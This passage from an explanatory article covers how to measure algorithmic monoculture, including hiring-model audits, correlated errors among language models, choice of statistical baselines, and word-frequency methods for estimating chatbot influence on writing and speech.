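Because nobody applies to 495 jobs, and many of the positions would be in the wrong country or profession, the researchers built a narrower set of models for each person. Each set contained the models that had scored the person and any other model that had scored at least one applicant in common with them. This raised the average number of models per person from 1.23 to 145. The researchers then drew k models at random from each person's set and calculated how often all k rejected the person. Applicants needed 25 applications to bring that rate below 0.1%, compared with ten under the baseline.

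In the original data, people chose which positions to apply for, and some may have applied only to jobs that suited them badly. Rescoring solves that problem, but it doesn't account for differences among applicants. In the example with weak and strong candidates, the baseline also falls below 0.1% at 10 applications, but the actual rate doesn't fall that low until 28, even though the employers are independent. Variation among applicants alone could therefore produce a gap as large as the one between 10 and 25 applications. To find the vendor's contribution, researchers would need to know how the same 939 people would fare with employers that do not use pymetrics.

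The exercise is still a good example for auditors. It required a random sample of applicants and the vendor's cooperation, and it produced 939 complete rows of decisions, whereas the real records held one or two decisions for most people. An auditor could use the same method to compare a vendor's models before and after an update, or to find which games account for most of the agreement.

### Disparities that pooling hides

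A second pattern in the same data depends less on a baseline. Under the "four-fifths rule", US regulators consider a hiring procedure suspect if it selects one group at less than 80% of the rate of the most-selected group and the difference is statistically significant. Researchers at pymetrics had found no such disparity when they pooled the company's applications. Bommasani and colleagues also found none when they pooled theirs. The models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90.

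Then they looked at each position separately. Among positions with enough data, 10.62% showed an adverse impact on Black applicants, and these positions received 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants the figures were 5.32% and 14.74%. Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to Lichtenberg's request for comment for *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'* (2026).

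Pooling applicants across jobs can hide disparities within each job. Suppose a warehouse job and a finance job each get 100 Black applicants and 100 white applicants. One model recommends 70% of Black applicants and 50% of white applicants for the warehouse job, and another recommends 40% and 70% for the finance job. The pooled rates are 55% and 60%, a ratio of 0.92, although both jobs fail the rule, in opposite directions. But testing hundreds of positions separately will turn up some disparities by chance. The researchers corrected for this with a standard method that limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5%. The correction reduced the number of positions flagged for Black applicants from 136 to 82, out of 772.

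This finding covers what the models recommended but doesn't isolate their influence, since recruiters reading résumés might have produced disparities of their own. Bana guesses that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race, and that models trained on a firm's current staff may reproduce a lack of diversity, but she told Smith that she had no causal evidence for this.

### Ten language models and the same applicant

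Employers increasingly use language models for the first screening of job applications. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested whether models from different companies would reject the same applicants. They used the base and post-trained versions of ten open models, including Google's Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 and IBM's Granite 4. A base version has only learned to predict text, while a post-trained version has been trained further to follow instructions and give useful answers.

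Each prompt described a vacancy and two applicants and asked which one to interview. The researchers made eight versions of one applicant and kept the other the same. The versions differed only in name, which signaled race and gender, and graduation year, which signaled age. With ten prompts for each of 76 occupations and 20 runs of every version, each model made 121,600 choices. Bone and colleagues call an applicant systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that applicant in fewer than half of the runs.

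The base models excluded 5.6% of applicants in this sense and the post-trained models 17.3%. If each model's preference were a separate coin toss, the figure would be about 1% (11 chances in 1,024). But an employer would want some agreement, since any competent judge should reject a poor match. Post-training made the choices depend more on how well an applicant's skills, degree and job titles fitted the vacancy, and Bone and colleagues attribute most of the rise in exclusions to this. The overall rate has the same weakness as the pymetrics comparison, because differences in applicants' quality will produce agreement even among judges who share nothing.

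The differences between groups are more informative, because the same applicant appears in all eight versions against the same rival, so qualifications can't explain them. Among the post-trained models, exclusion ranged from 12.2% in the least affected group to 21.7% in the most affected. Age accounted for most of the spread. Applicants whose graduation year suggested an age over 45 were excluded 20.1% of the time on average, compared with 14.5% for those who appeared to be under 35. Post-training shifted eight of the ten models against older applicants, so the age gap isn't due to a single model.

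For one model, AllenAI's Olmo 3, the researchers could also test versions saved at different stages of training. Most of the change appeared during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The bias against older applicants grew from 5 to 10 percentage points at that stage, which was also when the model improved most at matching applicants to jobs. This evidence is tentative because it comes from a single model, but it suggests how separate companies' models could develop the same bias, especially since many companies use the same public training data.

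The measured exclusion rate depends heavily on how the models are asked to assess applicants. When the researchers had the models rate one applicant at a time from 1 to 10, the post-trained models excluded between 47% and 55% of each group, and the base models excluded less than 1%. Older applicants again did worse. The short profiles also contain much less detail than real résumés, and all the models were small enough to run on one graphics processor, so the percentages are weak evidence about the larger commercial models that an employer might use.

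The study gives reason for caution when tracing a bias to its source. If ten employers in a city used ten different models and older applicants failed at all of them, the pattern would resemble the work of one shared model, and the vendors' market shares would not reveal the cause. Bommasani and colleagues make a related point when they advise regulators not to treat market concentration as a measure of systemic rejection.

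### Who is excluded, and how many

Even if a shared vendor causes more people to fail every screening, it may not leave more people without work. Hedden and Raghavan, whose simulations of pooled algorithms appeared earlier, argue that critics of monoculture have confused these two outcomes. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will go without, whether or not the firms share an algorithm. A firm that shares its ranking with others can't hire someone who has already accepted another job, so it moves down the list.

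In the smallest example, two firms each hire one of three candidates. If the firms share a ranking, the candidate ranked last is left out, and any given person is last in two of the six possible rankings. If each firm has its own ranking, there are 36 combinations, and a given person is left out in 12 of them, so the chance of being left out is one in three either way.

The conclusion would change if firms hired everyone who scored above a fixed line. A shared algorithm would then exclude more people, but only because separate algorithms would lead firms to create more jobs, which Hedden and Raghavan consider unrealistic. The pymetrics threshold is a fixed line, but it determines who reaches a recruiter, not who gets hired. Suppose 100 people apply to two firms, and each firm passes 50 of them to its recruiters and hires ten. About 25 people never reach a recruiter if the firms score applicants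 independently, compared with 50 if they share a score, but 20 people get jobs in both cases.

Kathleen Creel, who co-wrote the pymetrics study, has argued elsewhere that applicants have a chance at a job only if a human considers them. Hedden and Raghavan reply that an applicant can have a chance without getting that far, just as a sports team that misses the playoffs had a chance at the championship when the season began. They accept that an interview can bring practice and encouragement, but doubt that reaching a recruiter is worth much to someone who never hears about it and does not get the job.

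Hedden and Raghavan's argument is theoretical and assumes a fixed number of jobs. They acknowledge that firms using the same ranking may all pursue the same few candidates and fail to fill their posts. They also consider whether a shared algorithm would leave the same people jobless year after year, and conclude that it might or might not. If a shared ranking changes who is last, a different person is left out, whereas under separate rankings the same person can be left out even after every firm reverses its order.

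Bommasani and colleagues suggest that agencies that cannot link applicants' records might instead watch the unemployment rate and the length of job searches. If Hedden and Raghavan are right, a shared model could determine who is unemployed without changing the unemployment rate. The length of searches is more promising, since repeated rejection of the same people should produce more very long searches, though a recession would too.

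Hedden and Raghavan think monoculture helps auditors in one way, because discrimination is easier to find and correct when outcomes follow from one algorithm's ranking than when they depend on many rankings and the order in which firms hire. But they also think the best objection to monoculture may be that it discourages exploration. If every firm passes over a candidate whom the algorithm underrates, no firm learns that the algorithm was wrong. In a second simulation, firms hired over 200 rounds and learned from the results. Pooled information again did best, and a single limited source did worst.

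An auditor would also need the missing evidence about rejected people. Bana advises employers to let a random subset of applicants through the first stage and see how they do. One employer acting alone would learn whether its model rejects good candidates. If all of a vendor's clients exempted the same randomly chosen people, they would form a holdout group with the same mix of weak and strong applicants as everyone else. If a smaller share of them than of screened applicants were rejected everywhere, the gap would be evidence of the vendor's influence. The gap would not measure that influence exactly, because with a fixed number of jobs, some exempted people would take places that screened applicants would otherwise have had.

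## Choosing the baseline for independent decisions

The pymetrics comparison depended on a baseline that treated all applicants to a position as interchangeable. Researchers who study whether AI models agree too much face the same choice of baseline. Their data are easier to work with because hundreds of models have answered the same thousands of questions and the researchers know the right answers.

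### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. The one run by the AI company Hugging Face covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's HELM covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. Two accurate models often agree because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer.

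Each HELM question has three wrong options, so when two models both answer wrongly, they would agree a third of the time if they chose at random. The average pair agreed 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average pair agreed 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% expected by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models, and the effect of accuracy remained after Kim and colleagues accounted for shared origins. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the HELM questions both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

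To see how such agreement might affect hiring, the researchers had 20 language models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. They then simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all the firms used the same model, 75% would get none, because every firm would interview the same people.

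In a second simulation, each applicant could take only one job. Applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when all firms used one model, because those it ranked highly had many offers to choose from. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to find a job if firms ranked applicants at random, but only about twice as likely if they shared a model.

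Like the pymetrics baseline, however, random ranking ignores real differences between applicants. The leaderboard baseline similarly ignores that some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose that on every HELM question, 75% of wrong answers fell on one option and the rest were split evenly between the other two. Two models that erred independently would then agree on 0.75² + 2 × 0.125², or 59%, of the questions both got wrong, almost exactly the rate the researchers observed. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure ignores differences between wrong answers and between easy and hard questions.

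### Allowing for hard questions

Software engineers met this problem in the 1980s, when some hoped to make critical systems safer by running several separately written programs and taking a majority vote. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, by Knight and Leveson, reports an experiment in which students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. In a million test cases, there were 1,255 in which at least two versions failed. If the versions had failed independently, each at its own measured rate, there would have been about 126.

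Some students made the same mistake. For example, more than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is zero, as well as when it is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different programmers make mistakes in the same places.

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan reanalysed leaderboard data with a baseline that allows for difficulty. (Nikhil Garg is an author of both this paper and the one on correlated errors.) They borrowed it from item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions together:

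P(correct) = Φ(aθ + d)

Here θ is a model's ability, d is how easy the question is, and a is how sharply the question separates able models from weak ones. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability, so 0 becomes 50%, 1 becomes 84% and −1 becomes 16%. The fitted values of a, d and θ are the ones that make the observed answers most likely. Given these values, the baseline assumes that each model answers each question independently.

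The researchers then calculate a residual for every answer by scoring it 1 if correct or 0 if wrong and subtracting the fitted probability. A model that fails a question it had an 84% chance of getting right has a residual of −0.84. The excess correlation between two models is the correlation between their residuals across all the questions. It is positive if the two tend to do unexpectedly well, or unexpectedly badly, on the same questions.

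Suppose two models of average ability (θ = 0) take a test in which half the questions are easy (d = 1) and half are hard (d = −1), with a = 1 throughout. Each model gets half the answers right. A baseline that ignores difficulty predicts that the models will be both right or both wrong on 50% of the questions. They actually match on 73%, a correlation of about 0.47, although neither model influences the other. If the baseline uses the correct values of d, the excess correlation is zero.

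Jo and colleagues applied this baseline to 72 models from HELM and 451 from Hugging Face, and compared it with two earlier baselines, one used by Kim and colleagues and the other from *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025). The latter paper found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Its measure corrects for accuracy, since two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions, but it assumes that all questions are equally hard.

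Adding difficulty to the baseline removed much of the excess correlation. On HELM it almost disappeared, and for some pairs of models it changed sign, meaning that they failed together less often than the new baseline predicted. The results were similar whether the baseline was fitted to every answer option, which allowed for tempting wrong answers, or only to whether each answer was right.

Other studies have found agreement that remains after this kind of correction. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), models estimated unknown quantities, and the errors of two models had an average correlation of 0.83. The correlation was still 0.60 to 0.69 on measures that limit the effect of extreme quantities and remove the general trend in errors with size. Similar training text could produce this correlation, but so could peculiarities of the questions.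 The format of a test can also matter. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) found that the largest shared pattern among 24 models, apart from overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern stayed with the letters rather than the questions. It also depended on a single small model.

### When everyone in the data shares the model

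Correcting for difficulty can also hide a shared model's influence. In a second experiment, Jo and colleagues fitted the item-response baseline to OpenAI's models alone, and these looked independent of one another. When the researchers added models from other companies, the correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared. They found the same pattern with random forests, which are models that combine many decision trees.

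The baseline estimates a question's difficulty from the answers in the data. Suppose ten copies of one model all fail a question. If the data contain only those copies, the fitted chance of success is close to zero, all ten residuals are close to zero, and the question just looks very hard. If the data also include 90 unrelated models of similar ability, 80 of which answer correctly, the fitted chance rises to about 80%. Each copy then has a residual of about −0.8, and their shared failure becomes visible.

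Jo and colleagues prove a more general version of this. When the models and questions vary less, more combinations of ability and difficulty fit the data about equally well, and we can conclude less about what the models share.

Auditors could easily mistake the vendor's influence for applicants' weakness if they fitted an item-response baseline to the 939 applicants whom pymetrics rescored. Difficulty in that baseline would stand for how weak each applicant is. But all 495 models came from pymetrics, so an applicant whom they all marked down because of one badly designed game would look weak. With the original baseline, auditors could make the opposite error and attribute the effect of applicants' weakness to the vendor.

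### Why a flexible baseline can explain any agreement

The first theorem in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* is that a rich enough baseline can explain any pattern of agreement as the result of independent decisions. Suppose two banks each approve half of all loan applicants and always make the same decision about the same person. If the baseline treats each bank's decision as a separate coin toss, the banks should agree on half the applicants, but they agree on all of them.

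A different baseline could assume two equally common types of applicant, one that any bank would approve and one that any bank would reject. The type determines each bank's decision, so once it is known, learning one bank's decision adds no information about the other's. The decisions are therefore statistically independent given the type, and the baseline predicts exactly what happened. Two banks following the same chatbot could also have produced identical records.

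The proof for any number of deciders works the same way. Each pattern of decisions in the data is assigned its own type of applicant, who is certain to receive that pattern and is as common as the pattern is. Ten deciders who each say yes or no can produce 1,024 patterns, so 1,024 types are always enough. This baseline can fit any data, so a good fit is not evidence that the deciders are independent.

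Many baselines fall between the coin toss and the 1,024 types. Jo and colleagues use the term "null ladder" for a sequence of baselines in which each includes the one before it, so the unexplained part can only shrink or stay the same at each step. They built one by increasing the number of kinds of ability in the baseline from one to as many as 64, nearly the number of models in the HELM data. The excess correlations fell towards zero on both leaderboards.

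### What should count as difficulty

Some researchers leave difficulty out of the baseline. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examines commercial systems that recognise speech, facial expressions or the sentiment of a text. In all eleven of its datasets, the three competing systems failed on the same cases more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The paper deliberately does not correct for difficulty, because a case that is hard for one type of system may be easy for another or for a person. If every speech recogniser fails on an accent missing from the training data, correcting for the accent's difficulty would hide that shared failure. The paper adds that someone whom every system fails is harmed whatever the cause.

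They calculated that difficulty could explain their results only if about a quarter of cases were some 3.5 times as hard as average, which they consider extreme. A system that fails 20% of the time overall would then fail on 70% of the hard cases and about 3% of the rest. That gap is wide, but not obviously impossible if some recordings are noisy or some photographs are blurred.

A comparison with people is more informative. Toups and colleagues also examined 656 photographs of skin lesions that two AI models and two dermatologists had each classified as malignant or benign. Both pairs were right together and wrong together more often than they would have been if their errors were independent, and the excess was larger for the dermatologists. The dermatologists shared no model, though they may well have had similar training. Without their results, a reader might have attributed the AI models'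 excess to their being AI.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave three language models 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus and found that the models' errors correlated at 0.77. Some of this correlation comes from the measure, which subtracts the outcome (1 or 0) from each forecast. Two people who answered around 50% to every question would have highly correlated errors even if they had never met.

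Spiro also had human forecasts from before ChatGPT's release. Across five topics, the crowd's average errors in those forecasts already had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' errors. Five topics are very few, but the result suggests that people can share a model's biases without having consulted it, perhaps because the model learned those biases from human writing. On 179 questions that were open both before and after the release, the crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but once Spiro allowed for movement towards the true outcome, the remaining link was too small to distinguish from zero. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it does not rule out that chatbots influenced the crowd.

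### Baselines for an audit

Jo and colleagues recommend that evaluators first choose a varied and representative set of models and questions, and a set of reasonable baselines. Theory, not the data, should guide the choice of baselines. Evaluators must decide which sources of agreement to treat as normal, such as ability, difficulty or a shared design, and which they are trying to detect. They should then compare the results across all the baselines. A conclusion that holds under every baseline is defensible, but if it changes, they should look for the reason.

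Jo and colleagues applied this advice to their own conflicting results by allowing each model two kinds of ability. On Hugging Face, the models formed two clusters, which tended to match the models' developers and families rather than strengths in different subjects. The researchers therefore conclude that some monoculture exists there. On HELM, a single ability closely tied to accuracy was enough. They leave that case undecided because the models may all be too similar for a common weakness to show.

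An auditor can apply the same approach to people's decisions. Suppose half of all trades in a market are purchases. On days when a chatbot recommends a certain fund, purchases make up 60% of the fund's trades by chatbot users and 55% of its trades by investors known not to use the chatbot.

| Baseline | Expected share of purchases | Excess among users |
|---|---|---|
| Average for the whole market | 50% | 10 points |
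| Non-users trading the same fund on the same days | 55% | 5 points |
| Users' own average for that fund on those days | 60% | 0 points |

The whole-market average, which the herding measure H also uses, does not account for good news about the fund. The users' own average reflects both the news and the chatbot's influence. An auditor who chose a baseline after seeing the results could report a large effect, a small one or none. The auditor should therefore choose the main baseline in advance, publish the results for the others too, and include deciders known not to use the model.

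Non-users are the most useful comparison here, because they saw the same news about the same fund. The comparison is still inconclusive, because the chatbot's users may have liked such funds anyway, and non-users may have copied friends who use it. Non-users may also be hard to find once a model is popular, so an auditor may have to compare users with people who made similar decisions before its release, when the news was different.

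Excess agreement therefore justifies investigating a shared model but doesn't prove its influence. Examiners who look for cheating have long worked this way. Linacre (1992), in *Catching Copiers*, describes how to find pairs of candidates who chose the same wrong answers suspiciously often, but warns that "Statistical evidence cannot prove copying" and that a non-statistical investigation must follow. In an exam hall, that might mean checking who sat next to whom. For a chatbot, an investigator would need to find out who consulted it, what it told them, and whether they asked before or after deciding.

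## Words favoured by chatbots in writing and in speech

Investigators also look for a model's signatures, because agreement alone doesn't show which model is behind it. Most research on signatures has dealt with words. Early versions of ChatGPT used "delve", "meticulous" and "intricate" far more often than people did, and researchers have used such words to estimate how much text chatbots produce. Some have also tested whether people pick up a chatbot's vocabulary in their own speech, which comes closer to measuring its influence on them.

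### Estimating a share without judging any text

Suppose a word appears in 1% of texts that people write, 11% of texts that a model writes, and 3% of a collection of unknown authorship. If the model wrote a share α of the collection, the word should appear in (1 − α) × 1% + α × 11% of it. Setting this equal to 3% gives

α = (3 − 1)/(11 − 1) = 20%

The calculation needs no watermark and no help from the provider.

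Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, extended the idea to all adjectives at once and applied it to reviews of papers submitted to AI conferences. They took the human rates from reviews written before ChatGPT's release. For the model rates, they had a language model review papers under the instructions that human reviewers receive. From these rates they calculated the probability that a person, P(x), or the model, Q(x), would produce the particular set of adjectives in each sentence x. Their estimate is the α that makes the whole collection most probable, which means maximising

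Σ log[(1 − α)P(x) + αQ(x)]

over all the sentences.

In tests on mixtures of human and model reviews in known proportions, estimates of the model's share fell within 2.4 percentage points of the true figure. For the ICLR conference, the estimated share of sentences that a model had substantially altered rose from 1.6% in the last peer reviews before ChatGPT to 10.6% a year later. The estimated share was 16.9% for EMNLP, a conference on language technology. Reviews for *Nature* journals showed no significant change.

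These figures measure chatbot use. Having ChatGPT correct only typos and grammar barely raised the estimate. A review that ChatGPT expanded from a person's outline counted as model text, although the verdict on the paper could be entirely the reviewer's own.

The same word rates are a poor guide to whether the model wrote any single text. In the example above, 89% of the model's texts lack the telltale word, so its absence is weak evidence that a person wrote the text. A text that contains the word has a 73% chance of being the model's (0.2 × 0.11 ÷ 0.03), so an editor who accused its author of using the model would be wrong more than a quarter of the time. Estimates of the model's share of a large group of texts are more reliable because chance differences between texts average out. The standard error is 17 percentage points for 100 texts but only 1.7 for 10,000. Tracking more telltale words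 improves both the group estimate and the judgement of a single text, but a short text contains few of them.

A bigger collection cannot correct a wrong reference rate. If real users' prompts lead the model to use the word in 6% of texts instead of 11%, the same 3% implies that the model wrote 40% of the collection. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, cite two mixture studies of computer-science abstracts from early 2024, which estimated 35% and 18%. They attribute the difference to the prompts and models used to produce the reference texts. The latest estimates they list from Liang's group, for September 2024, are 23% for computer-science abstracts and 9% for abstracts in *Nature* journals.

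### Counting excess words

Dmitry Kobak and colleagues did not need reference texts because they compared newer texts in a collection with older ones. According to *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), they examined 15 million abstracts in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, and concluded that a language model had helped to write at least 13.5% of those published in 2024. They also listed 379 words that had become unusually common and that suit any subject, such as "these", "potential" and "delves".

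Holzwarth and Kobak's newer method uses the same list. For each word, they fit a straight line to its use from 2018 to 2022 and extend the line to later years. In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of biomedical abstracts, while the line predicted 33%. The gap of 17 points is a lower bound on the share of abstracts written or edited with a model. Such a bound is usually far below the true share, because some of those abstracts would have contained "these" anyway and others still don't contain it.

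The mixture formula gives a better bound. If q is the observed share, p the expected share without models and m the share among model-edited texts, then

β = (q − p)/(m − p)

where β is the share of texts that a model edited. Nobody knows m, but it can't exceed 100%, so β is at least 17/67, or 25%.

For a single word, m may be far below 100%, so the researchers counted texts that contained at least one word from a list. Nearly every model-edited text contains a word from a long enough list, which brings m close to 100% and the bound close to the true share. If the list is too long, nearly every human text also contains one of the words, and there is no excess left to measure. The researchers tried lists of different lengths, discarded those with a large margin of error, and kept the one that gave the highest bound.

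By this method, a model had helped with 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers in December 2025. A paper counts towards the 89% if a model edited any part of it, even to translate a paragraph. In passages of equal length, the researchers found signs of a model in 68% of those from discussion sections and 32% of those from methods sections. The figure for abstracts in 2024 was 31%, compared with 14% by the older method, so much of the apparent growth since Kobak's first estimate comes from better measurement. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) puts the figure for engineering abstracts in 2025 at 26.9%, which is probably an underestimate because it uses the older method.

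The most recent estimate comes from *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026), which applies Holzwarth's estimator to abstracts in Korean and gets 41.9% for 2025 and 72.1% for 2026. The result held up in placebo tests on other years. Experiments with model-written abstracts suggested that light polishing alone could not have produced so large a shift.

All these estimates depend on the extended line. In simulations, Holzwarth and colleagues recovered the true share to within two percentage points, but they supplied the human word rates instead of predicting them. In real data, if people adopt words that chatbots overuse and write them unaided, the method counts their writing as model-edited. The researchers think this effect is small and note that over 70% of respondents to a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley reported using language models to help with writing.

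To measure a chatbot's influence on people, researchers need to identify the words people choose without its help, but in written text these look the same as words pasted from its output.

### Looking for influence in unscripted speech

In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) searched podcasts for words that ChatGPT uses especially often, because people can't paste text into a spontaneous conversation. An expanded 2026 version of the study covers 824,634 episodes, with 737,083 hours of talk.

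They began by measuring how strongly ChatGPT favours each word. They asked GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4-turbo to polish, improve or clarify scientific abstracts, nearly all from before ChatGPT's release, and calculated

GPT score = ln[m/(1 − m)] − ln[h/(1 − h)]

where h is the share of original texts that contain the word and m is the share of edited versions that do. A score of zero means that editing leaves the word as common as before. The word in the first example (1% and 11%) would score 2.5. "Delve" scored above 4, so editing multiplied its odds of appearing more than fifty times. Because nobody knows which models and prompts people really use, the researchers calculated each score under 1,000 random weightings and took the median.

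To find unscripted talk, the researchers first kept only episodes with at least two speakers and four exchanges in a ten-minute stretch from the middle. Three people who didn't know the study's purpose then rated 399 episodes by listening for filler words, hesitations, repetitions and corrections, which are rare when someone reads aloud. A classifier trained on these ratings was about 90% accurate and helped reduce 1.4 million candidate episodes to the final set. The classifier used only the middle of each episode, while the word counts covered all of it. The counts could therefore still include a "delve" from an introduction that ChatGPT wrote and the host read out before a spontaneous interview.

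ChatGPT reached most of the English-speaking world at the same time, so there was no unaffected country to compare with. The researchers instead built a synthetic control for each word out of other words. For "delve", they started with words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids. They removed the 20 closest in meaning, since a synonym such as "explore" might become rarer as "delve" spread. From the rest, they took the 100 words whose use had followed that of "delve" most closely over the previous six years, and weighted them to match it. They also used a language model to exclude irrelevant uses, such as mentions of Taylor Swift in the count for "swift".

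As a placebo test, they repeated the analysis for each of the 100 comparison words. After the release, "delve" diverged from its synthetic control more than any comparison word did from its own, relative to how closely each word had matched its control before. This gives a p-value of 1/101, or about 0.01, the lowest possible with 100 placebo words.

| Podcast category | Use of "delve" 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release | Use in the last six months of data, to April 2026 |
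|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 44% above synthetic control | 15% below |
| Education | 32% above | 11% below |
| Business | 31% above | 30% below |
| Sample across categories | 9% above | 35% below |

The 95% confidence interval for the 44% rise is 22% to 63%. In sports podcasts, use of "delve" was 7% below its control over the same months. Some podcasters may have said "delve" to joke about ChatGPT's frequent use of the word, which was becoming well known by spring 2024. The check on word meanings was not designed to remove such mentions.

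The results for other words are less open to that objection. Yakura and colleagues analysed 3,535 word stems (groups of forms such as "delve" and "delving") in science and technology podcasts. Among the 36 stems with the highest GPT scores, growth in use sped up for 28 and slowed down for eight after the release, relative to their controls. On average, their growth increased by about 7% a year, compared with 3% for the top tenth of stems and 1% for all stems. When the researchers shuffled the scores among the stems at random, the top 36 exceeded 3% about one time in twenty. Leaving out "delve" made little difference. Words that ChatGPT avoids did not become rarer.

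The researchers also moved the assumed release date month by month. For 28 earlier dates, the top stems showed no acceleration on average. Acceleration appeared only once the period under study reached the actual release. This is useful evidence on timing, but it is weaker than 28 separate tests would be, because neighbouring dates share most of their data.

The design depends heavily on the GPT score. When the researchers ignored it and looked for the words whose use had changed most, the steepest falls were in "pandemic", "vaccine", "corona" and "virus", while "python" and "gpu" were among those that rose. The end of the pandemic and the boom in machine learning are common causes, and a study that relied on timing alone would have mistaken their effects for ChatGPT's.

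### An experiment with synonyms

The podcast data don't show who had used ChatGPT. To test whether talking with a chatbot is enough to change someone's speech, Yakura and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment with 496 people. Each participant played a game in which they had to identify which of six pictures a chatbot based on GPT-4o was describing. For each of nine pairs of synonyms, such as "mug" and "cup", the researchers randomly chose which word the chatbot would consistently use with each participant. After each round, participants described the picture aloud.

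During the game, participants used the chatbot's word 61% of the time and the alternative 17% of the time. They then spent three minutes on arithmetic and pattern puzzles before describing new pictures without the chatbot. They still used its word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. When asked which word they preferred, they picked the chatbot's 63% of the time. Only 15 of the 496 participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

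Because the researchers chose the words at random, the experiment shows influence directly, but only over minutes and only on the choice between synonyms. It doesn't show whether the effect lasts for weeks or extends to opinions. People also copy one another's words in conversation, and the increase was about as large as earlier studies had found between human partners.

### Why "delve" fell

"Delve" became rarer again from about the middle of 2024, possibly because ChatGPT changed. In Yakura's tests on abstracts, editing with GPT-3.5-turbo multiplied the odds of "delve" by about 380. The figure was about 100 for GPT-4-turbo, 40 for GPT-4o and 0.7 for GPT-5, which used the word less than people did.

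Another explanation is that people had learned to recognise "delve" as a chatbot word. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, counted words in the abstracts of all papers posted on the preprint server arXiv from 2018 to 2024. The use of "delve", "intricate" and similar words began to fall in April 2024, just after researchers had publicly identified them as typical of ChatGPT and before GPT-4o appeared in May. The use of "significant", which a less widely cited paper had identified at about the same time, kept rising. Geng and Trotta conclude that authors were still using chatbots but removing the conspicuous words.

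The timing favours their explanation but does not settle the matter. The version of GPT-4-turbo that Yakura's group tested, dated 9 April 2024, already had a much weaker preference for "delve" than GPT-3.5. In Korea, old marker words gave way to new ones at the same times in the Korean and English abstracts of the same articles. New models would explain that pattern better than authors' embarrassment about particular English words.

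In speech, a changed model can't easily explain the whole decline. If ChatGPT had only stopped spreading "delve", the word should have returned to its expected level, but it fell below that level. Even if GPT-5 had edited everything podcasters said, odds of 0.7 would lower the use of a rare word by only about 30%, while the fall in the sample across categories was 35%. Some speakers were therefore probably avoiding the word. But the estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 7% to 57% below the expected level, and it relies on a synthetic control extended more than three years past the release.

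Both explanations are probably right for "delve". However, "meticulous" and "showcase" remained unusually common in podcasts, although researchers had publicly linked "meticulous" and "showcasing" to chatbots and GPT-5 no longer overuses most of the signature words. People may have adopted these words permanently, or may have been hearing them from one another.

### Monitoring with signatures that expire

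By 2026 the share of papers edited by models was approaching 90%, but an auditor who had tracked only "delve" would have concluded that ChatGPT's influence on language had disappeared. A word can stop indicating a model's influence while the model is still gaining users.

Outdated reference rates cause a similar error. Suppose a new model uses the word from the first example in only 3% of its texts. If the model wrote 20% of a collection, the word will appear in 1.4% of the texts, and an auditor who still assumes 11% will estimate the model's share at 4%. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026), a study of peer review, used word rates that Liang's group derived from abstracts published before November 2023 and machine paraphrases of them. A study that uses such rates may miss much of what later models write.

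Geng and Trotta recommend tracking common words, including those that chatbots use too rarely. The use of "is" and "are" in abstracts has declined steadily, and few authors would think to put them back. A small change in the use of a common word can only be detected in a large collection of texts, so this approach is of little use for a short text. Conspicuous words are easier to detect at first but also easier to remove. When Geng and Trotta told a model to avoid four words it favoured, it used them much less but did not stop entirely.

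Publishing a list of signature words may therefore shorten its useful life. An auditor could keep some markers private and update the list with each new model, using dated samples of the model's output. The samples need to come from several providers. Yakura and colleagues benefited from about 18 months when GPT-3.5 dominated the market, and they note that attribution has become harder as people have started using many different models. If several chatbots favour the same word, its spread shows that chatbots had an influence but not which chatbot was responsible.

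### How newcomers can move an average

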